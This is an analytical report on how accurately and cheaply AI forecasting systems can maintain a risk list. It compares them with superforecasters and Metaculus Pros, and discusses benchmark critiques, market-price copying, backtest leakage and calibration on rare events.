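
If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from similar text and often read the same search results. In Metaculus' own bots, all five forecasts normally start from one summary of the news. Rerunning the prompt with that summary won't recover an event the search missed, such as a break-in.

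A bigger team of bots can even forecast worse than a smaller one. In the summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots together had a head-to-head score of −0.26 against Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The second score means that the full group typically gave the true outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did. Shared mistakes can explain why the extra 264 bots didn't help, but probably not the whole drop, because adding equally good forecasters with the same errors would leave the score roughly unchanged. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but scores declined as teams grew beyond ten. Metaculus attributed that decline to the added bots being less skilled.

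A risk team needs a few good forecasters that make different errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models combined could beat a stronger one. The researchers took ForecastBench forecasts from 70 model configurations and sorted the configurations into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. Within each group, they combined the forecasts of every pair that left out the best forecaster. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster.

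This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers identified the successful pairs after seeing the results. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best forecaster when the researchers combined the forecasts using weights learned from a separate set of resolved questions, and 6% did with a plain average. Larger teams hardly helped. There were 11 successful groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

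For a risk team, the more useful result may be that 96% of pairs with learned weights did at least as well as both of their members. Even this result calls for some caution, because Peng and colleagues split their questions into training and test halves at random, whereas a real programme has to learn from last year's questions to forecast next year's. Each training half also held about 500 or more sub-questions, and the 100-question organization would need more than a year and a half to resolve that many.

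Peng and colleagues also found that some combinations of models with openly available weights were competitive. That could matter to an intelligence agency or an AI company that can't send its list of concerns to an outside supplier. Peng and colleagues cite Aitchison and colleagues, who found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated and that a somewhat weaker but different model can contribute more. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, included the model Grok for a similar reason.

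### Updating without false alarms

A programme can rerun its forecasts on a fixed schedule or whenever relevant news appears. A fixed schedule is simple and treats every question equally, but it spends money on questions where little has changed and may update urgent ones a day or a week late. News-triggered reruns are faster, but only if the news filter picks out the stories that matter.

Triggers also have a bias that could seriously distort a risk list. News stories don't report that a deadline has come closer without incident, so if only alarming stories prompt reruns, forecasts will go up and stay up. The safest arrangement seems to be a cheap scheduled rerun of every forecast, with extra runs when important news arrives. The FutureEval tournaments can't show whether this is right, because each question stays open to bots for only 90 minutes. Their scores measure how well a bot makes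 a forecast and provide little evidence of how well it revises one over six months.

Frequent reruns can also produce false changes in risk, because language models give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose single forecasts of one question have a standard deviation of five percentage points. An average of five such forecasts has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the difference between two days' averages has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The average would then change by more than about six points on one day in 20 by chance alone. On a list of 100 questions, that means roughly five false changes every day, or 1,800 a year, and a team that investigated them all would soon stop taking the forecasts seriously.

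The five-point scatter is an assumption, but any organization can measure its own by running the system several times in one afternoon. When a forecast jumps, the program can run the question again before alerting anyone. It can also rerun the model on yesterday's articles. If the probability moves just as much with the old articles, the news did not cause the change. To make this second check, the program must save its research, as one builder in the study by Dhawka and colleagues already does for testing.

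The same builder reruns a practice question on whether humans will go extinct by 2100, because day-to-day news barely affects the answer. A risk team could monitor a few similarly stable questions. If the forecasts for all of them shift in the same week, something in the forecasting system has probably changed.

Switching systems can also look like a change in risk. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, compares two commercial forecasters' estimates of the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI. FutureSearch's system answered 1% and Preseen's answered 2.2%. An organization that switched from FutureSearch to Preseen would see its estimate more than double even if the risk had stayed the same, so it needs to test a system again after any change of model.

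Some bots also change their forecasts when other forecasters do. One builder instructs a bot to start from a human crowd's prediction, where one exists, and adjust it for the news, so the bot's forecast will move with the crowd's whether or not the crowd has good reason to move. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question matters for internal risks because no betting market covers a company's own safety incidents. A system that relies on market prices elsewhere may do worse without them.

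### The price of 36,500 forecasts

Updating 100 questions every day takes 36,500 forecasts a year. Published prices for a single forecast vary widely. Abstraction's *Deploying a Forecasting Bot* reports $0.109 for the unmodified Metaculus template. One builder interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues paid about $1 per question, and another estimated €3. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 in credits for a FutureSearch forecast of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

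| System | Price per forecast | 100 questions weekly, per year | 100 questions daily, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified template bot | $0.109 | $567 | $3,979 |
| First builder's bot | about $1 | $5,200 | $36,500 |
| Second builder's bot | about €3 | €15,600 | €109,500 |
| FutureSearch, retail | $8 | $41,600 | $292,000 |

These figures are rough because language model prices change quickly, the template's price depends on the model that runs it, and a large customer would presumably pay less than FutureSearch's retail rate. Daily updates might also cost less than first forecasts if the program reuses its research.

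A team of ten people updating the same list once a week needs about 8,700 hours a year, which costs about $520,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. The most expensive automated option in the table costs slightly more than half as much and updates the list seven times as often.

Spending more on a forecast improves accuracy up to a point. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasons for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. In the survey of bot makers, however, cost per question was only weakly linked to performance, and Metaculus could not distinguish the link from chance. One of the interviewed builders used two or three times as many tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge, and saw little improvement.

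The organization could therefore run the template on all 100 questions every day and send only the ten most serious to the $8 service once a week. This would cost about $8,100 a year.

Testing changes to a bot adds to the cost. At $1 per question, running a modified bot on 100 old questions costs $100, which discouraged builders who hoped to win a few thousand dollars at best. An organization can afford that, but a builder who paid it called the results "really noisy", even with dozens of questions. Small improvements may therefore be impossible to confirm at a reasonable price.

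### The work that remains

Someone still has to write and resolve the questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. At that rate, the 100-question organization would annul about 29 of its 320 questions a year.

Data sources also take work to access and maintain. Builders told Dhawka and colleagues that useful data often sits in interactive dashboards, where a person can find it by clicking through filters but a search tool can't. One builder wanted plywood prices from Home Depot, an American hardware chain, but found the company's data so restricted that collecting it risked a ban. Some builders get around such obstacles by giving the bot control of a web browser or by writing a separate connection for each source, though these connections can break when a website changes.

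Builders worry most about failures that produce no error message. One builder's bot had a bug that sometimes inserted the wrong text into the prompt. The model still returned a plausible probability, though probably a much worse one, and nothing looked broken. Two other builders had set up email alerts for failures, but one of them found that the bot sometimes made no forecast and reported no error. On a risk list, a missing update could look the same as a stable risk, so the program should display the time of the last successful forecast beside every probability.

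Reading a bot's logs takes little time once the bot is running. During development, one team spent at least half its time on logs. Afterwards, one builder spent ten minutes a day on them and another a couple of hours a month, mostly on forecasts that looked strange. Reading everything would be impractical, because one bot produces ten megabytes of logs per forecast, which would come to a gigabyte a day if it forecast 100 questions a day.

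It is unclear how much this review improves accuracy. In the survey, Metaculus found no relationship between a bot's score and whether its maker reviewed outputs by hand. Bots with more hours of development tended to score better, but after correcting for having tested 33 features, Metaculus could not rule out chance for any of them. Several of the builders interviewed found that elaborate additions made no difference or made things worse. One of the most successful said that every attempt to "do something fancy" had been worse than letting the model reason on its own. Organizations also benefit from a simple system because a new employee can understand it.

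A rough annual budget for the 100-question organization might look like this:

| Task | Hours a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 320 questions | 160 | Assumes 30 minutes each |
| Resolving 320 questions | 70 | 13 minutes each with AI assistance |
| Reviewing odd forecasts | 42 | 10 minutes per working day |
| Repairing sources and software | 104 | Assumes two hours a week |
| Testing the system four times | 32 | Assumes one day each time |
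| Total | 408 | |

The 408 hours amount to a little under a quarter of one full-time job. The assumptions may understate the work. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed only prize winners, who were presumably better than most at keeping a bot running and did not have to write or resolve the tournament's questions. Even if every entry were doubled, the work would take less than half of one full-time job, compared with about five full-time jobs for the human panel. At $60 an hour, the 408 hours cost about $24,500, or six times the computing bill for daily forecasts with the template bot.

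## How accurate automated forecasters are

Two tests compare automated forecasters with the best human ones on events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with a group of superforecasters, and Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots compete against its Pro Forecasters. The human forecasters led both tests in 2025. By summer 2026, neither test showed a reliable difference between them and the best automated systems, though Good Judgment disputes much of what the Institute concludes from ForecastBench.

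### ForecastBench

Every two weeks the Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public statistics. One from September 2025 was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average over the past year. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One was whether US health officials would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. In the main competition, forecasters see each market question alongside the source platform's probability, which is usually about ten days old.

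The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer systems answer different ones. A plain Brier score would reward whoever got the easier set, so the Institute corrects for difficulty. For a market question the correction is

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Suppose one forecaster scores 0.16 where the market scored 0.20, and another scores 0.02 where the market scored 0.01. Subtracting the market's score gives the first −0.04 and the second +0.01, so the first has the better adjusted score despite its worse raw score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that separates the effect of question difficulty from that of forecaster skill. The Institute gives market and dataset questions equal weight and reports the result on the usual Brier scale.

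*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and GPT-4.5 60%. The median forecast of the general public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate at which they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

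The Institute then opened the competition to outside teams, which could add search tools, extra training or ensembles. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that systems from xAI and Cassi AI were tied behind the superforecasters, with a remaining gap of 0.017.

In July 2026 the Institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters in the preliminary rankings, which is less surprising because forecasters can do well on these questions by looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. The Institute added that its results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

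### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus gives bots and human forecasters, called Pros, the same questions. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the bot tournament's 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

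The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the roughly 200 questions the Pros didn't answer. Had Metaculus used the shared questions to choose the team, it would have favoured bots that got lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score, where a negative number means the Pros were more accurate.

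| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Q2 2025 result came from 93 questions. Metaculus calculated that if the teams were equally good, a Pro lead this large would occur only about once in 100,000 tries. For summer 2026, Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies the approximate interval in the table. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Wilson finds no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784).

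The interval shrank by more than half between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of questions barely changed. The difference between the bot and Pro teams typically varied by about 42 points from one question to the next in Q2 2025, but by about 18 in spring 2026. This suggests that the bots' forecasts moved much closer to the Pros' on individual questions as well as on average.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, the kind that make up most risk lists, and +3.47 on questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because the samples are small.

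### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament held three times a year. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third. The season had only about fifty questions, so luck played a part, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, late in the summer season, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. An AI then won the Cup for the first time, according to a September article in Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The fall season runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

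De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but he regards the Cup results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. Whoever wins a contest with more than a thousand entrants is likely to have had luck as well as skill. Metaculus also eventually shows participants the crowd's combined forecast on its main site, so a Cup bot may be able to use it.

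A Cup ranking also depends on how many questions an entrant answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. All 32 entrants ahead of it were therefore in that group, compared with only 21 of the 1,097 behind it, so its place in the top 3% overstates its judgment. Still, a forecaster that answers every question would appeal to an organization whose volunteers have gradually stopped taking part.

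### Why a missing difference is not equality

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if two forecasters were equally accurate. In the July ForecastBench results, the p-value for the gap between Cassi's system and superforecasters was 0.41, which is consistent with the system being equally accurate, slightly better or slightly worse. For the xAI and Google DeepMind submissions, the values ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, so chance would produce gaps at least as large as theirs about one time in six or seven. That is too often to prove a difference, but it is hardly evidence that none exists. A test with few questions can miss a real difference, and one with only five would fail to distinguish almost any two competent forecasters.

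The interval is more useful than the p-value. In spring 2026 it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the probability that the bot team typically gave the true outcome was between 5% lower and 2% higher than the Pros'. An organization that had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of five points could just accept the spring result, but not the summer one. Pooling the two seasons, assuming the true gap was the same in both, gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, which is decent evidence that the gap has become small. To narrow the interval to one point either side, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments like the one in spring.

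On ForecastBench, much of the uncertainty comes from the human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, counts 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their dataset questions had resolved but only 57 of their market questions. The two types of question count equally, so half of the human score depends on those 57. The superforecasters beat the market on them by 0.0173 Brier points, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 that more AI forecasts can't narrow.

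Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing the July ForecastBench results and the Cup. "Equal" reasonably describes the best systems' results on these questions, if it means "too close to separate". "Beat" is true of the summer Cup, but it is a stronger claim than the Institute made in July.

### Why teams and individuals rank differently

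Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring 2026, but the Pro team and the bot team almost tied. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Part of the explanation is that pooling forecasts helped the bots, which came from different builders and could not communicate with one another. The best single bot scored −4.51 in spring. Pooling may have helped the Pros less because they could already read one another's forecasts and comments. Each Pro's score would then include some of the group's knowledge, making individual Pros look stronger and leaving less for the median to add.

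Individual rankings are also noisier, because the more forecasters Metaculus compares, the more likely it is that one of them is misranked by chance. The top Pro averaged 25.3 points (interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the top bot averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5).

The best single bot's score of −4.51 is a better guide than the team's score if an organization subscribes to one service, but the team's score is more relevant if it combines several. A score of −4.51 means the bot put about 4% less probability on the true outcome.

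ForecastBench compares the median forecast of many superforecasters with one system at a time. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results objected that this was unfair to the models, since the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than its individual members. This objection was reasonable when the leading entry was GPT-4.5 with a simple prompt, but it applies less now that the leader is Cassi's system, which itself combines several models.

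### The 2024 human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, has published the most detailed criticism of ForecastBench. Preseen, Cassi and other startups sell automated forecasts. Both sides' commercial interests give readers reason to check their arguments, and readers can do some of that with the benchmark's public data.

The first complaint is that the Institute compares improving machines with people it last sampled in 2024. Good Judgment adds that those people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas its superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Both points are correct, and the Institute warns that its statistical link between 2024 and the present grows less reliable with time.

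The effect on the result is harder to judge, because the adjusted score depends on markets being as hard to beat now as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders use AI, the score underrates the newer systems, and if prices have become less accurate, it overrates them. Dominus checked another possible source of bias, forecasters' tendency to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their advantage only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

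The leaderboard itself can mislead anyone who follows it over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave superforecasters a lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. These figures use the Brier Index, a 0–100 scale on which higher is better and constant answers of 50% score 50. By August the superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. The superforecasters had not become worse, since their forecasts date from 2024. Dominus traced the drop to the formula

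Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the average difficulty of all the market questions. C rose by 37% between April and August, which lowered the index of every forecaster whose adjusted score stayed the same.

The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems. Metaculus recruits Pros for each comparison, lets them talk to one another and gives them the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment cites these tournaments to support its own position, saying that the Pros have been winning "by a large margin". That was true in Q2 2025, but in spring 2026 the margin was 1.25 points. Good Judgment fairly objects that the questions are short-term. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and machines update their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers. Such a contest would be much closer to continuous risk monitoring than either existing test.

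Good Judgment also objects to the market questions themselves. The Institute values them because they often require judgment about novel events, but its examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A forecaster can answer both largely by consulting a database, so a lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgment than the Institute's description suggests.

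The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by 5 December. Alexander was still citing the July post on 19 November, after talking to people at the Institute.

### Copied market prices

The most serious objection is that automated forecasters may copy the market prices they are shown. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. Good Judgment complains that the Institute's July announcement didn't mention this.

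A month later, Dominus tested every entry with enough resolved questions against the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Submitting the older market price given in the prompt would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, higher than most entries on the leaderboard.

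The Institute's baseline models scored a median of 68.1 when the prompt included the market price and 51.5 when it did not, barely better than answering 50% every time. These models had no access to news, so a system that can search should do better than 51.5 without the price. But an organization that chooses a forecaster by its leaderboard score may find it much less accurate on events that no market covers.

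Superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Copying the market price therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison between people and machines, but it means the test measures how much a forecaster can improve on a price that is already good.

Only the superforecaster median and Cassi's system from May 2026 came close to showing that they could add something. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 Brier points (p = 0.004 before the correction). Dominus reports both results uncorrected because other people had singled out these entries beforehand. That is a good reason for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for ranking first on largely the same questions. About 90 entries could plausibly be as good as the market. If none of them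 had a real advantage and their results were independent, there would be roughly a 30% chance that at least one would do as well as Cassi's system by luck.

Cassi openly uses market prices. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This is a sensible practice that human forecasters also use. Bastani and colleagues reported that the review improved the score by nearly 0.01, when the whole gap to superforecasters was 0.017.

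*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, found that across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the information general-purpose models added to a liquid market's price stayed near zero and did not increase as the models grew. Superforecasters added far more in the one round that included them. This fits Dominus' results, where the only AI entry that came close to beating the market was a specialized system.

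In the Metaculus tournaments, the bots can't have drawn level with the Pros by copying them, because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts. But the bots can still look up a betting market or, on the questions that Metaculus shares with its main site, perhaps the public crowd's forecast. The Pros can do the same. A cleaner test would compare the two teams only on questions that no market or public platform has covered.

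### The test on interest rates

Good Judgment's other evidence comes from the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment says that the AI matched the market but did not beat it, and that, according to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the AI had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters, Good Judgment says, have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, their probability of a cut held at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.

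This supports the suspicion that some systems rely on prices, but the test is small. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison covers about 14 decisions. On the September cut, raising the forecast from 92% to 100% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064. A forecast of 100% is expected to score better than 92% only if the true chance is above 96%, and one meeting isn't enough to tell whether it was.

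Good Judgment also points to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices shifted toward an end to Federal Reserve rate increases and superforecasters rightly kept their forecasts. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices would have had to move with them. That is true of an AI that only follows prices, but the example does not show what a system that also weighs other evidence would have done. Interest rates are also unusually hard to forecast better than the market, because so many professionals trade on them. The AI's failure to beat the market on rates therefore reveals little about its accuracy on questions that have no market.

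### How leaked answers flatter backtests

The Financial Times backtested its AI system on events whose outcomes were already known, and took precautions against leaked answers. Any leak would have helped the AI, so leakage can't explain why it failed to beat the market. When an AI does well in a backtest, leakage is one of the first explanations to rule out.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that leaks of this kind make many claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust. Answers can leak in several ways. A model's training data may include events after its stated cut-off date, especially if its developer has trained it further since. A search restricted to old articles can still return pages that were updated later. Even an unaltered article can hint at the answer, since today's search engine may rank it highly because of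 later events.

The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose a backtest built in December 2026 from resolved questions includes one on whether an AI company will report a theft of its model weights before 2030. That question can be in the set only if a company has already reported a theft, because it can't resolve No until 2030. A system that noticed this pattern could answer Yes without knowing anything about security. Most entries on a risk list are also about whether an event will happen before a deadline, so an organization that tests a forecaster on its own old questions should include only those whose deadlines have passed.

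A modest leak of answers is enough to change the result. If a system with a Brier score of 0.101 found the answers to one question in five and scored zero on those, its average would fall to 0.081. That would have closed the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by collecting every forecast before the outcome exists. For the same reason, *AI Forecasting in 2026* distrusts claims of parity that rest on backtests. A supplier may offer the 100-question organization a backtest because it has no other evidence for that type of question. The organization can instead ask for dated forecasts on open questions, or run two systems side by side on its own list for six months. About 160 questions would resolve in that time. If the difference between the systems varied as much from question to question as the difference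 between the spring 2026 teams did, the trial would measure the average difference to within about three points.

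## Whether that accuracy carries over to risk questions

Automated forecasters are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that mostly resolve within months and often have a history of similar events. But many entries on a risk list concern events that have never happened, or depend on what the organization does next, how fast AI improves, or facts that outsiders can't see.

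The objection to short-term questions applies to ForecastBench as well as to the Metaculus tournaments. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out in early 2026 that the benchmark's longer-range questions, which call for more judgment, were still open. Any young benchmark's results will lean toward short-term questions, since those resolve first. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) says that people who practise on short-term questions may also pick up habits that mislead them on long-term ones, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than they first think.

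A good overall score can also hide weakness on particular topics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for news. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude had similar Brier scores overall, 0.183 for Opus 4.1 and 0.192 for the newer Opus 4.6. But on the 34 questions about geopolitics, the newer version did worse, scoring 0.229 against 0.102. That is a small sample, and search would probably have helped both, but a ministry that chose between them by overall score would not have seen this difference.

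### Why rare events take so long to score

Suppose that every risk in a set has a true chance of 3%. One forecaster gives each of them 3% and another gives 1%, so the second understates every risk by two-thirds. On a single question, the second forecaster's Brier score minus the first's is

0.9801 − 0.9409 = 0.0392 if the event happens

0.0001 − 0.0009 = −0.0008 if it does not

The better forecaster therefore loses slightly on 97% of the questions and wins by more on the other 3%. The average advantage is 0.03 × 0.0392 − 0.97 × 0.0008 = 0.0004, and the standard deviation is 0.0068. For the advantage to equal two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out luck, the number of independent questions has to be

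n = (2 × 0.0068 / 0.0004)² ≈ 1,160

The general formula is n = 16p(1 − p)/(p − q)², where p is the true chance and q is the mistaken forecast. The table applies it to three levels of risk, each understated by the same proportion.

| True chance | Mistaken forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 84 |
| 3% | 1% | about 1,160 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | about 12,000 |

The 100-question organization resolves about 320 questions a year. Even if all of them were 3% risks, it would need more than three and a half years to resolve the 1,160 needed to tell the two forecasters apart, and by then it would probably have replaced its forecasting system. With that many questions, the measured advantage has only about a 50% chance of reaching two standard errors. An 80% chance would require about 2,350 questions. The questions must also be independent. If one stolen password exposes five companies,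 the five resulting incidents provide little more evidence than one would.

Switching to the logarithmic score helps only a little, since it still needs about 840 questions. Counting events takes only about 290, if the organization shows that 1% is too low by checking whether the observed frequency is two standard errors above it. The organization should expect about nine events among those questions, while the second forecaster would expect three. This only works if the forecaster gave all the questions about the same probability, and a 0.3% risk would still take about 3,000 questions.

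### Calibration at low probabilities

Researchers can avoid the wait by replaying a simulated world until they know an event's true probability. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with two games, the city simulator Micropolis and the strategy game Freeciv. They paused each game, gave 24 language models a written report on its state, and asked about later events. They then ran the game 1,000 times from the same point. If a city suffered a given disaster in 15 of those runs, the disaster's true probability was 1.5%.

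Every model overestimated the rare events, which the researchers defined as those with a true chance of 5% or less.

| | Micropolis | Freeciv |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true chance | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

A team that used the Micropolis forecasts without adjusting them would expect five to 30 of every 100 such events to happen, when only one or two would. The more capable models overestimated less in that game.

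Part of the error comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked events that the replays had shown to be unlikely, and any forecaster who knows less than the simulator will tend to overestimate the probability of such events, even if their forecasts are well calibrated overall. In Freeciv, the models also gave low probabilities to 50 events that were almost certain, so they seem to have understood the game poorly rather than had a problem specific to rare events. The nine models that beat the base rate in Freeciv were those that gave the lowest forecasts in general, which made them less accurate on likelier events.

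The test conditions were also harsher than those in a real programme. The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning setting, answered dozens of questions at once and couldn't search for anything. Lee and colleagues report that the size of the error depends on such details, so an organization can't correct its own system's forecasts just by dividing them by ten.

Evidence from real events is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the models it tested were better calibrated than the market on 1,367 resolved events, but 76% of those were sports. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that leading models' stated probabilities on prediction markets exceed the observed frequencies, and that the gap can be larger for models that reason for longer. Li and colleagues cite a test by Nel (2025) in which leading models were systematically overconfident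 on 300 questions. According to the survey, a guarantee of accuracy on average also does not ensure accuracy during rare, extreme events. A language model's forecast of 3% may be a sensible way to rank a risk on a list, but nobody has shown that about three in a hundred events given that forecast will happen.

### Growth that may stop

Epidemics, financial bubbles and cyberattacks can grow rapidly and then collapse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models can make worse forecasts of data that follow this pattern. In one experiment, they generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them. Models saw the first 60 steps as unlabelled numbers and gave a range for later values. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and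 accuracy. When the growth was linear but could end in the same kind of fall, the correlation was +0.61, so the possibility of a collapse alone did not cause the problem.

The more capable models detected exponential growth and projected it further, which pushed the top of their forecast ranges far above what happened. The same pattern appeared in real data on Covid-19, US house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza, where growth was less extreme. Identifying the Covid-19 data in the prompt reversed the pattern, but naming the country and currency crisis did not improve the hyperinflation forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, but its central forecast was still about seven million times too high.

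Lee and colleagues later found the seemingly opposite error, with forecasts that were usually too low. In Freeciv, 150 turns ahead, results exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with 25% for a calibrated forecaster. For measles, 20 weeks ahead, results exceeded it 82% of the time. Both findings can be true if the forecasts are usually too low and occasionally much too high, because a few very large errors can dominate an average score.

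A yes-or-no question can hide this problem. When asked whether infections will exceed 10,000, a forecaster who expects 20,000 and one who expects 20 million will give much the same answer, although a hospital would prepare very differently for the two. A risk team should therefore ask for a range whenever the quantity could grow quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions of this type to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

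### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given another event or decision. Risk teams need such forecasts because managers want to know what would reduce a risk. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether AI was better at them than an average smart person.

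Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a manager. Suppose 20% of an AI company's new models have a serious flaw. The company delays 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones, and a delay halves the chance of an incident for both kinds of model.

| Chance of an incident | Delayed | Released on time |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 20% | 40% |
| Sound model | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional forecast, given the company's habits | 14% | 4% |
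| Causal forecast, if the company treated every model this way | 4.8% | 9.6% |

The conditional forecasts are correct, because most delayed models are flawed. But a manager who read them as advice would conclude that delays more than triple the risk, when they halve it. The manager needs the causal forecast in the last row.

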